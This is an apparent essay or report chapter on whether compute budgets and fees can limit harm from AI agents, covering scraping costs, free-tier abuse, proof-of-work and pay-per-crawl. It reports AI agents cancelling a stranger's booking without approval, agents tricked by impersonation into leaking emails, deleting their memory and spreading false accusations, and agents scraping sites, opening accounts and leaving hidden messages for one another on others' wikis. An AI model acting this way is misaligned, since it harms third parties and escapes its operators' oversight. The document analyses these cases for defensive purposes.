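The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a notice the day after ABC News reported the incident. ASD (2026) says the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. The notice cites the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes the user's blog, which describes the bot as helpful rather than malicious.

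Losing a place in the queue for a gym class is a minor harm, but the same flaw in a hospital's appointment system could let the agent cancel someone's urgent scan without spending any more. A limit on the number of bookings would have reduced the harm from the advance bookings, since each one took a place that another customer might have wanted, but the removal took only one cancellation.

### Six agents and twenty testers

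The fullest record of such acts comes from an experiment designed to provoke them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

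The paper describes eleven cases, one of which happened after the two weeks ended. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate failure rates in ordinary use. People also prompted most of what the agents did.

None of the most serious harms involved a purchase. In one case, a tester who had no authority over an agent told it that time was running out. The agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but disclosed it when a tester asked for the whole message.

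One agent wiped its own mail setup while trying to keep a secret, and its owner had to reinstall the setup. A tester had asked the agent to delete an email, but it had no tool for deleting single messages. It proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and the tester agreed. The reset left the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

A tester impersonated the agent's owner by changing only a display name. In a channel where the agent already knew the tester, it checked the account number and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and to reassign administrator access.

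A tester later used the same trick to spread a false accusation. Posing as the owner, she told the agent that a man with an invented name was planning to harm people and instructed it to warn as many others as possible. The agent emailed its entire contact list. Within minutes, recipients were asking the researchers about the message.

The agents withstood many other attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake administrator commands. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and that one success was enough to erase the agent's memory.

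### Loops that a budget might miss

Some of the cases involved runaway resource use, which compute budgets are meant to stop. A tester told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. But Shapira and colleagues put the total at only about 60,000 tokens, which would have cost 60 cents even at the bicycle shop's higher price of $10 per million. A hundred times as many tokens would have cost $60, or $6.67 a day, still within the shop's daily budget of $10. A budget for the whole task could have ended the conversation, but only if the owner had set it very low.

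In other cases, agents or testers used up resources that no token budget counts. When a tester asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background scripts that had no instruction to stop and ran on the owner's server without calling the model. In another case, a tester disabled an agent's email server by sending about ten messages with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each.

### Why the first act is different

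Halving a compute budget halves the most harm that mass messages can do. An act such as cancelling a stranger's booking does all its damage the first time, so the total harm H is either the full harm h of that act or nothing, depending on whether the budget B covers its cost c:

H = h if B ≥ c, and H = 0 if B < c.

The table compares the 0.3-cent spam messages from the earlier example with attack articles at $1.10 each.

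| Daily compute budget | Maximum loss to spam readers | Attack articles it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $27,800 | 454 |
| $5 | $278 | 4 |
| $1.10 | $61 | 1 |
| 50 cents | $28 | 0 |

A budget limits how many people an agent can attack, which matters because Shambaugh expects that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands. But it protects the first target only if it is too small to cover the article, and a budget that small would also not cover a bug fix that needs the same amount of reading. Many other acts cost even less. Cancelling a booking would cost 7 cents if it took ten short model calls, as opening an account did for the shop's agent.

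A small budget also offers some protection against accidents, because an agent that does less has fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose one action in 10,000 does serious damage. The chance of at least one such action among N is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N,

which is 9.5% for 1,000 actions and 1% for 100. The operator gives up 90% of the agent's useful work to get that reduction, and each remaining action is as risky as before. The calculation also assumes that mistakes happen at random. The attack on Shambaugh followed a rejection, which an agent could meet on its first day.

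### How long the operator stayed unknown

Acts like these are probably rarer than spam. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his, whereas agents from iLands sent one researcher about 40 emails in a week. If such acts are also easier to trace, reputation and the law might be able to deal with them. But their rarity makes them harder to block, because a filter has few similar cases to learn from.

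The agent itself posted the link to the article, so the article was easy to trace to an account. Finding the person running the agent took longer. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to contact him, and several news outlets covered the story. Robert Lehmann, who answered a request for help, showed him how to reconstruct the agent's working hours from its GitHub activity. The pattern suggested a program was at work but did not reveal who was running it. The agent kept working for the six days the operator remained unknown, and then the operator came forward voluntarily.

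Even then, the operator stayed anonymous. Shambaugh had found clues to their location but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

The operator had given the agent separate accounts and spread its work across several model providers so that no single company could see all of its activity. GitHub and the providers may still have held login or payment records that a court could demand. Payment records can therefore help investigators even when the amount paid is too small to limit the harm. An operator who runs an open model at home leaves no such records with a model provider.

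Tracing a harmful message can also lead to the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, anyone who traced the email containing the false accusation would have reached the agent's owner, who had not given the order.

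## Scraping, free accounts and other people's servers

Computing has a market price, so its cost is easier to measure than the harm done by an attack article. When an agent fetches a web page or opens a free account, the website's owner or the company offering the account usually pays for the servers, bandwidth and staff, without billing the agent's operator. A spending limit can count these costs only if the owner or company finds a way to charge the operator for them.

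### What one page costs each side

Scraping means using a program to collect pages or data from websites in bulk. The program sends a short request for each page, and the site's server finds or builds the page and returns it. The bicycle shop's agent paid 1.2 cents for each page its model read. Its script cost just under a cent to write, no matter how many pages it then fetched.

The site's cost depends largely on caching, which means keeping ready-made copies of pages. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes caching at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. When several people request the same article, the data centre nearest to them keeps a copy and sends them that. If nobody has requested an article for a while, the request goes to a core data centre, which looks the page up. Most readers receive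 copies because people tend to read the same popular articles. A scraper also collects pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of its requests reach the core data centre.

Bots made about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same requests, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

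Serving a page costs a site little. Suppose a page contains 100 kilobytes of data, bandwidth costs the site 5 cents per gigabyte, and building an uncached page takes one second on a processor that costs 5 cents an hour. A cached page then costs the site 0.0005 cents and an uncached one about 0.0019 cents.

| What the agent does | Operator's token cost | Site's cost if every page is cached | Site's cost if none is |
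|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads 500 pages | $6.00 | 0.25 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Script fetches 500 pages | 0.9 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Script fetches 50,000 pages | 0.9 cents | 25 cents | 94 cents |
| Script fetches 5 million pages | 0.9 cents | $25 | $94 |

When a model reads every page it scrapes, the operator pays over 600 times as much as the site does, and a compute budget runs out long before the people running the site would notice anything. Scraping this way is one of the few free actions that a compute budget limits well, but that protection is lost if a script reads the pages instead of the model.

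Even five million pages cost the site less than $100 here, but the calculation leaves out two larger burdens, staff time and overload. One hour of work by an engineer who earns $75 an hour costs as much as serving about four million uncached pages, and Mueller and colleagues describe "constant disruption" for the team that has to block scrapers. Scripts can also overload a database. If it can work on 60 queries at a time and a demanding query takes a minute, a script that sends one such query per second will keep it full, and everyone else has to wait.

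### What site operators have measured

Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, video and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. Mueller and colleagues attribute this largely to programs collecting images for AI models. The growth used up capacity that Wikimedia keeps for sudden surges of interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

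Wikimedia may have made the problem worse by offering no bulk download of its images for over a decade. HaeB, a commenter who works on the Wikipedia community newspaper *The Signpost*, pointed out that scrapers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which strains the servers much less than millions of separate requests. Mueller replied that scrapers still scrape material when a bulk download exists, because their operators want tools that work on any site. A bulk download of the images would therefore help mainly with scrapers whose operators are willing to use it.

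A more serious failure began on 7 May 2026, when scrapers overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikidata, a free database of facts. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Six servers were returning results from data more than 20 hours old. The disruption lasted almost 95 hours.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' record of the outage, reports that the overloaded database began rejecting updates from Wikimedia's own software. The backlog then triggered a safeguard that restricted requests to the main Wikidata site as well. Engineers imposed rate limits on Friday, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had chosen whom to limit from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and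 the sample had missed one scraper. On Monday they found the scraper in the query service's logs and applied a rule against it, and timeouts returned to normal.

A sample like this counts requests, not the work each one causes, so it can easily miss a scraper that sends relatively few but demanding queries. The delay also matters for spending limits, because Wikimedia could not have charged the scraper's operator until it found the scraper, which took four days.

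In October, Wikimedia said that agents it believed OpenAI had operated may have contributed to this outage. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. The evidence for this activity is stronger than the evidence that it caused the outage. The engineers blamed scrapers without saying who ran them, and the query service was already fragile because it depends on database software abandoned in 2018.

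Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, said the foundation was already paying for the increased activity. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity. That spending does not cover Wikimedia's servers, and it came too late to stop any agent.

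Crossref, which maintains a free public index of scholarly publications, had similar trouble on 23 June 2026, with two short outages. Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026) describes one user who was trying various ways to get around its rate limits. Crossref did not say whether the user was running an AI agent.

A large number of scans can still put little load on a server. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that OpenAI's agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months. That is about one scan every eight minutes, which would add almost nothing to the cost of running an ordinary web server, whatever the agents were looking for.

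### Training crawlers and agents on an errand

Much of the load on websites comes from crawlers that AI companies run to collect training data. These programs follow links and save the pages they find. They do not need to run an AI model on each page, and a limit that a user sets on a personal agent does not affect them. A personal agent, by contrast, fetches pages to answer someone's question or carry out a task.

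Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and can estimate the size of each group. PPC Land reports that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in Cloudflare's figures for early June 2026. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests that month were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. At least another 36% came from crawlers that combine training with search or agent use, so the groups overlap.

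Fetching on a user's behalf is smaller than training but has grown quickly. Cloudflare found that it increased more than 15-fold during 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* reports that search and user-requested fetching together made up 11.92% of requests from verified AI crawlers that quarter, up from 3.14% a year earlier. Training made up 47%. Cloudflare noted that user-requested fetching followed a daily cycle in July 2025, which suggests that it rises and falls with the number of people using chatbots.

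Wikimedia's 2025 figures are therefore good evidence of what scraping costs a website, but weak evidence about runaway agents. An agent that looks up three pages to answer a question usually has its model read them, so its operator pays far more than the sites do. But the agents that Wikimedia reported in October fetched millions of pages, as a training crawler would, even though they appeared to be working on tasks. Cloudflare's count of verified crawlers would also miss any agent that poses as an ordinary browser.

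### Many small allowances

A free tier gives each new account a small amount of a paid service. This allowance limits what one account can take, but someone with k accounts can take k times as much.

The best-known case is PurpleUrchin, a cryptocurrency-mining operation that researchers at the security company Sysdig described in 2022. Mining earns digital coins by doing large amounts of computation. PurpleUrchin mined on services that give programmers free computing time to build and test software. It opened accounts automatically, then used each one to run mining software disguised as an ordinary programming job. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could follow the same steps.

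The Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Sysdig's findings, gives the number of accounts and the estimated monthly cost of each to its provider. Multiplying the two gives the total monthly cost if every account used its full allowance.

| Provider | Accounts found | Cost per account per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | More than 30 | $15 | About $450 |
| Heroku | 2,000 | $7 to $10 | $14,000 to $20,000 |
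| Buddy | 900 | $7 to $10 | $6,300 to $9,000 |

At these rates, mining one coin of the cryptocurrency Monero would cost a provider more than $100,000, according to Sysdig researchers quoted by TechTarget. A Monero was worth around $150 at the time, so providers would lose more than $600 for each dollar the miners gained. Sysdig was estimating other companies' costs from outside, and spare computing time may cost a provider much less. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the loss is still over $60 for each dollar gained. The mining would not have been profitable if the miners had paid for the computing themselves, according to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*.

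A year later, Sysdig found miners using Google's AI platform through free online courses that included access to it. Google paid for the computing (Clark, 2023, *Google’s Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*).

An agent could do the same on a small budget. The bicycle shop's agent spent 7 cents in tokens to open a free account, so its $10 compute budget would cover 142 accounts. If each cost its provider $7 a month, the providers would lose $994 a month. Many services ask for a payment card, which would stop an agent that has none. An agent with a card could still open accounts under a $50 payment cap, since the provider usually charges the card little or nothing until the free allowance runs out.

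Free access to AI models can also make the compute budget irrelevant. The penetration-testing agent PentestChain is built to work this way, turning to the free tiers of cloud providers. If a model provider allowed each new account 100 free calls a day, an agent with 50 accounts would have 5,000 a day. Those calls would be worth $35 at the 0.7 cents that the shop pays to write an email, but the operator's records would show no spending.

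Some evidence suggests that agents now open accounts without anyone telling them to. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security examined public traces of OpenAI's agents from March to September 2026. The company concluded that the agents had taken data, most of it public, from the websites of 55 organisations. It also concluded that they had created accounts with email, browser and website-scanning services, apparently in some cases to unlock extra features. No outside expert had confirmed the findings when Smalley wrote, and OpenAI said much of the activity involved routine research tasks. The case suggests that agents will open free accounts when these help with a task, but it does not show them collecting accounts by the thousand, as PurpleUrchin did.

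### Message boards on other people's sites

OpenAI's agents also used several public websites to leave messages for one another. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest known case is DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months in 2026.

That is about 250 short edits a day, which cost almost nothing to store, but moderators had to remove them. They started deleting the pages in June, while at least one agent directed the others to a backup page. Agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have linked likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but that most of these had only a handful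 of posts and much of the evidence is unconfirmed.

Agents changed the settings of a citation tool at Wikimedia, and the foundation believes they were trying to fetch data from other sites through its servers. They also tried and failed to do this with a note-taking tool. If an agent succeeds, the server's owner pays for the traffic and may be blamed for it. Wikimedia has engineers who can investigate, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports a concern from the foundation's statement that many smaller sites lack the staff or money to do so. A volunteer who runs a wiki alone may not notice a problem until several thousand new pages have appeared.

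### Ending free access

A company that loses money on free accounts can stop offering them, and a website can require visitors to log in or charge crawlers for each page. Michael Clark of Sysdig predicted in 2022 that abuse would lead providers to withdraw their free tiers or raise their prices. Heroku had already announced that it would end its free plans that November, and said its staff were spending an extraordinary amount of effort on fraud and abuse.

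Ending free accounts stops people from abusing them, but it also takes them away from students, hobbyists and small charities. Suppose a provider has 100,000 free accounts and 5% of them are abusive. Closing them all stops 5,000 abusers and takes the service away from 95,000 other people. The provider may still gain, because it no longer pays for those 95,000 either, so its decision is a poor guide to whether the public gains. Free services can also survive heavy abuse, as Yahoo's email did.

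Wikimedia has fewer options. In their presentation *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, foundation staff members Petrillo and Müller say that putting Wikipedia behind a wall is "opposed to our mission". Wikimedia has instead asked heavy users to pay for a dedicated service and tightened its limits on the rest. Petrillo and Müller warn that robots are hard to tell apart, so a limit meant for one badly behaved scraper can affect everybody who reuses the material.

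The limits that engineers imposed during the May outage also affected legitimate users, and the engineers later lifted them. Novaknown reports that in January, when scrapers had taken the query service down completely, a hasty block shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. Users of OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up data, got errors in the spring when they tried to match their records with Wikidata. About 44% of respondents to its 2024 survey rely on that feature, and its developers now have to adapt it to Wikimedia's changing limits, according to OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service* (2026).

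Limits can also block copying that Wikimedia wants to protect. Its principles support anyone's right to copy the whole collection and start a rival site, which HaeB considers an important check on the foundation's power. Its 2025 rules for robots cap media downloads at 25 megabits per second. If the average file is 3 megabytes, copying all 144 million of them at that speed would take more than four years.

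## Charging for actions that are now free

The owner of a free service could charge a small amount for each use instead of closing it. People who favour this think spending limits fail only because so many harmful actions are free. If each email or page request cost money, it would count towards an agent's spending limit, and an agent that sent too many would reach that limit.

The price does not have to be money. In the oldest proposal, senders pay in computing time.

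### Postage in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed deterring junk email by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. Dwork and Naor did not want to charge money, because a note to a friend should not cost as much as a postage stamp. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving a thousand puzzles also had to take about a thousand times as long as solving one, so that bulk senders could not save time on each message.

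Dwork and Naor included two exemptions. Recipients could list regular correspondents, whose mail would need no puzzle. Senders of legitimate bulk mail could pay a fee to an authority that knew a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles, and the authority could pass the fee on to the recipients.

Adam Back proposed a simpler system, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of this work. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a long number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes the current form of the puzzle, which works like this for email:

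1. The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and a counter.
2. It computes the hash of that line.
3. If the hash, written in binary, begins with n zeros, the program attaches the line to the email. If not, it changes the counter and tries again.
4. The recipient's program hashes the line once and checks the zeros, the address and the date. It also checks that nobody has used the line before.

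The sender can only find a solution by guessing. Each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of working, so the sender needs 2ⁿ guesses on average, while the recipient can check the answer with one hash. *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) gives the same figures. With n = 20, the sender needs about a million guesses, and each extra zero doubles that number. Because the line contains the recipient's address, a spammer cannot use one solution for two recipients.

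Back noticed that an attacker could exploit this scheme by spending a year solving puzzles dated for the same day, then using them all at once to overload a server. He suggested adding something unpredictable to the line, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. A website can avoid the problem by setting each visitor a fresh puzzle, and can make the puzzles harder when its server is busy.

### How long the puzzle would have to take

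The best-known objection is a calculation by Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*. They first assumed that a spammer buys ordinary computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from it. If puzzles made spam scarcer, the price of sending it might return to an earlier peak of 0.1 cents per email. At that price, 2,000 emails would bring in the $2, so the puzzle must keep each machine below 2,000 emails a day:

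86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000 emails = 43.2 seconds per email.

The average machine used for legitimate email sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would choose fast machines, and solving times for even the most uniform puzzles then available differed fourfold between computers. A puzzle that limits a fast machine to 2,000 emails a day would limit a slow one to 500, only about eight times the legitimate average.

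Laurie and Clayton then assumed that spammers steal their computing time, which they thought more realistic. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam to 1% of that number would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. That limit is only about four times the number of legitimate emails an average machine sends.

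Many honest senders send far more email than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 0.62% sent more than eight times the average and 1.56% sent more than four times. Many people also turn on their computers shortly before sending mail, so they cannot spread the work of solving puzzles over 24 hours. A 346-second puzzle allows about ten emails an hour, and Laurie and Clayton found that an hourly limit this strict would hinder 13% of legitimate users.

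The prices and volumes are now out of date, and the records cover one provider on one weekday. The underlying problem remains that puzzles are easiest for whoever has the most computing power or can steal it. According to a commentary on CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made puzzles unusable for email.

A charge in money would not depend on the speed of the sender's machine, but it would still be expensive for honest senders. In the slides for their talk, Laurie and Clayton put the cost of charging 1 cent per email at $91 billion a year, which matches the total for legitimate email alone.

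### Prices that depend on reputation

Laurie and Clayton tested requiring the same proof of work from every sender. Back objected that a system could require it only for first contact, which would exempt most ordinary mail. In a mailing-list post on *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the result but said it would introduce many complications.

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) describes a system in which email senders must solve a computational puzzle for each message. The puzzle takes a new sender 350 seconds. After 14 emails with no detected spam, it takes 10 seconds. If a filter flags an email as spam, the puzzles for the next 14 emails take 350 seconds each. Liu and Camp simulated this system with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders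 spent 52.

Most of the honest senders' 52 seconds comes from the filter's mistakes. With a 1% error rate, roughly one honest email in eight falls within a penalty period.

A filter that catches 99% of spam could delete it without needing a puzzle, but the puzzle is useful because it works with a much less accurate filter. If the filter caught only one spam email in five, the puzzles would still take a spammer more than 330 seconds on average, because a single detection makes those for the next 14 emails take longer. The reply therefore succeeds on its own assumptions, provided false alarms stay rare and senders cannot easily replace a bad reputation.

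The second condition is harder to meet today. If a processor costs 5 cents an hour, as in the earlier web-server example, a new sender can solve the first 14 puzzles for about 7 cents. An agent could send 14 harmless emails from each new address and then begin its real campaign at the low price. A hijacked business account would already have a good reputation.

The scheme also needs wide adoption. Liu acknowledges in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that few people had adopted such puzzles and that models like this one assume everyone starts using them at once.

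### An agent sending 1,000 messages a day

At 5 cents per processor-hour, a 43.2-second puzzle costs 0.06 cents and a 346-second puzzle costs 0.48 cents. An agent sending 1,000 messages a day would pay 60 cents a day with the shorter puzzle or $4.80 with the longer one. A puzzle would have to run for 12 minutes to cost one cent, so a one-cent fee per message, paid in money, is a stronger test of the idea. The same agent would then pay $10 a day.

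The table applies that fee to four kinds of sender, using costs and income from the earlier cases. The newsletter is an invented example.

| Sender of 1,000 messages | Income | Cost without the fee | Cost with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | 0.8 cents | 8 cents | $10.08 |
| Agent selling $20 jobs, at one cent per email | $20 per sale | $10 | $20 |
| AI phishing, at the middle estimate | $1,720 | $50 | $60 |
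| Charity newsletter to its members | None | Almost nothing | About $10 |

The fee would end mass advertising like Storm's, which earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message. The agent selling jobs would need one sale per 1,000 emails to cover its costs, instead of one per 2,000, so it might choose its recipients more carefully. The fee would have little effect on the phisher. The charity might give up its newsletter even though its members want it, unless members could exempt it from the fee, as Dwork and Naor proposed.

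A runaway agent may not react to the price. The club secretary's agent is not trying to make a profit, and its operator is on holiday and not reading the bills. A one-cent fee per message would stop it only if its spending were also capped. If it writes to 1,000 people each morning, a $20 cap on total spending would stop it after two mornings. A limit on each separate payment would not, because each payment is only one cent.

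The fee also reduces the harm an agent can do within its budget. With $5 a day and a token cost of 0.3 cents per message, the agent could waste $278 worth of readers' time. If each message also carried a one-cent fee, the same $5 would cover 385 messages and the loss would fall to $64. Charging the operator for all the time lost would require a fee of 16.7 cents per message, or $167 for the day's 1,000 messages, and few honest senders would pay 16.7 cents to send an ordinary email.

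### Deposits that the recipient can keep

A refundable deposit could be much larger than a fee without costing welcome senders much. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) propose such a deposit, which they call an attention bond, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. The recipient sets the amount a stranger must put down before a message arrives, then reads the message and decides whether to keep the money or return it. People the recipient already knows can write without a deposit.

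If the deposit is φ and the recipient keeps it with probability p, the sender's expected cost per message is

cost of sending + p × φ.

With a 25-cent deposit, an agent writing to 1,000 strangers has to put down $250. If the recipients keep 80% of the deposits, the agent loses $200. If they keep only 2%, it loses $5, half what the one-cent fee would have cost. A payment cap would also limit how many messages could await a decision at once. The bicycle shop's $50 would cover 200 at a time.

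Loder and colleagues show that deposits can sometimes do better than a perfect filter. For example, a perfect filter would block a message that wastes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time, even if it is worth $1 to the sender. If the recipient instead reads the message and keeps the sender's 25-cent deposit, the recipient gains a net 15 cents and the sender a net 75 cents. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a trial, and depends on how the values of messages are distributed.

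Some experimental evidence supports the idea of charging senders. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment with email stamps in which people who had to pay sent fewer messages and were more selective. But recipients did not treat a stamp as a sign that a message was worth reading.

A recipient who can keep deposits has a reason to attract messages just to collect the money. Loder and colleagues recognise that people might misrepresent their interests to do this. Agents would make it easier, since one operator could open thousands of mailboxes, have agents post as eager customers, and keep every deposit. A critic on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice predicted that the system would cost billions of dollars to build and become a constant source of fraud.

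Deposits would not stop a successful phisher either. Losing a 25-cent deposit on every email is a small expense if the phisher expects to make $1.72 from each one, and a victim who believes the message may even refund the deposit.

### Puzzles at the entrance to a website

Hashcash never became common for email, but website operators have revived its puzzle to slow down scrapers. Anubis, a free program, gives a new visitor's browser a puzzle before showing the page. At the default setting, the hash must begin with four zeros in hexadecimal, which has 16 possible digits, so the browser needs 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average. The visitor then receives a cookie that allows access for a week.

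The site kernel.org, which distributes the Linux operating system, adopted these puzzles to protect its archives from AI crawlers. Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the site, disliked them but thought the alternatives were worse, including depending on a particular company. The announcement came before the puzzles went live on the archives, so it gives reasons for the decision but no evidence of whether the puzzles worked.

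Ormandy, in *Anubis*, estimated in August 2025 what the puzzles cost a determined crawler. He assumed that 11,508 websites used Anubis, one for each person who had starred the project on GitHub. A small rented computer of the kind Google offers free could make about 2.1 million guesses a second, so a week's access to every site would take

11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds.

Six minutes of computing at 5 cents an hour costs half a cent.

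Ormandy's calculation assumes that a scraper needs only one cookie per site. A site operator posting as Symbiote had just found more than a million requests from over 500,000 internet addresses that apparently belonged to hacked computers. Someone replied that such a scraper would need a separate solution for each address. At Ormandy's speed, 500,000 solutions would take 4.3 hours and cost about 22 cents for one site. Doing this for all 11,508 sites would cost $2,500 a week, a real expense for a hobbyist but a minor one for an AI company.

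Making the puzzles harder would mostly delay human visitors. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, roughly estimates that a scraper's own program solves the default puzzle in 1.3 milliseconds, while a person waits one to five seconds for the page. On his figures, a scraper's program guesses 100 times as fast as the script in a browser. A puzzle that took a scraper 72 seconds, or a tenth of a cent's worth of processor time, would therefore take a person's browser two hours. This is a worse form of the difficulty Laurie and Clayton described, since the fast machines they worried about were only four times as fast.

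Zakaria asked an AI model to read the kernel.org archive, and the model ran into an Anubis puzzle. It wrote a program that solves the puzzles and opens a full browser if that fails. Basic scrapers cannot run the script that Anubis sends, so Anubis may keep them out even if the puzzle takes little computation to solve. But this protection disappears once an agent can write the missing software itself.

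*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that supports the same conclusion. Between January and May 2026, the researchers sent six AI agents to fill in forms on test websites they had built with different defences, including Anubis, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence. However, the researchers could tell all six from human visitors by combining technical details of their connections and browsers, and attempts to hide often made an agent easier to spot. For these agents, detection was a more promising defence than requiring them to solve a puzzle.

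### Charging crawlers in money or tokens

Websites used to get visitors from search engines in return for letting them copy their pages. AI crawlers send far fewer. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* reports that very few people click through to a site relative to how often AI bots scrape it.

Cloudflare began testing a scheme called pay per crawl in July 2025. A website's owner sets a price for each request from a crawler, while people using ordinary browsers pay nothing. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and a standard web code meaning "payment required". If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

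At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per page, the bicycle shop's agent would pay 50 cents for 500 pages. A script that fetched 50,000 pages would use up the $50 payment cap, although writing it cost less than a cent in tokens. Five million pages would cost $5,000, while the site would spend only $25 to $94 serving them, so the price could also cover some of the staff time that scraping takes up.

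Pay per crawl charges only crawlers that the site can recognise. A crawler that poses as a person's browser gets the page free, so the scheme needs good detection. The results from Fayolle and colleagues suggest that such detection is possible against current agents, though the agents' designers can study the signals it uses and change them.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes charging agents in tokens instead. Its puzzles combine word clues with general knowledge, so the agent has to run its AI model to solve them. A compute budget would then also limit agents that use scripts to fetch pages. If each page required a puzzle that took 2,000 output tokens, 50,000 pages would cost $1,000 at the shop's prices, even if a script fetched them.

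The puzzles are expensive for websites too. Solving them cost at most 9.2 times as much as creating them, so a puzzle that costs an agent two cents to solve would cost the site at least 0.2 cents to create. That is over 100 times the earlier estimate for serving an uncached page. Human participants solved only some of the puzzles in 11 minutes, while a browser agent solved them all in two to five minutes. The method might suit an expensive service that only agents use, but it would drive human readers away from an ordinary website. An operator who runs a model at home would pay only for electricity to solve the puzzles.

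### Where a price works

Fees suit actions that an agent repeats many times for a small gain, as long as someone controls the point of entry. Sending emails, requesting pages and opening free accounts often fit this description. By Sysdig's estimates, PurpleUrchin's miners gained only one or two cents a month from each account. A $1 deposit per account, which the provider kept if it found abuse, would have made the scheme a heavy loss. It would also have limited the bicycle shop's agent, which had a $50 payment cap, to 50 accounts instead of 142.

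Some free actions should stay free even though agents can abuse them. A fee for filing a claim in a German social court would discourage AI-written claims. But these courts hear disputes over welfare benefits, and the people with the strongest claims may be the least able to pay. A deposit would have the same problem for claimants who could not afford it.

Charging for an action does little to deter a single damaging act. If publishing an article cost $1, the attack on Shambaugh would have cost the agent's operator about $2.10 instead of $1.10, and each of the agent's useful posts would also have cost $1 more. A higher charge would deter more attacks, but it would also deter more ordinary publishing, because the site sets the price before anyone knows whether an article will harm its subject.

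When an agent uses a stolen account, the owner gets the bill. Sending 1,000 messages from a hijacked mailbox at a cent each would cost the owner $10. The charge might alert the owner, and a cap on the mailbox could limit the amount. An intruder may avoid the charge by exploiting a flaw to bypass the payment system.

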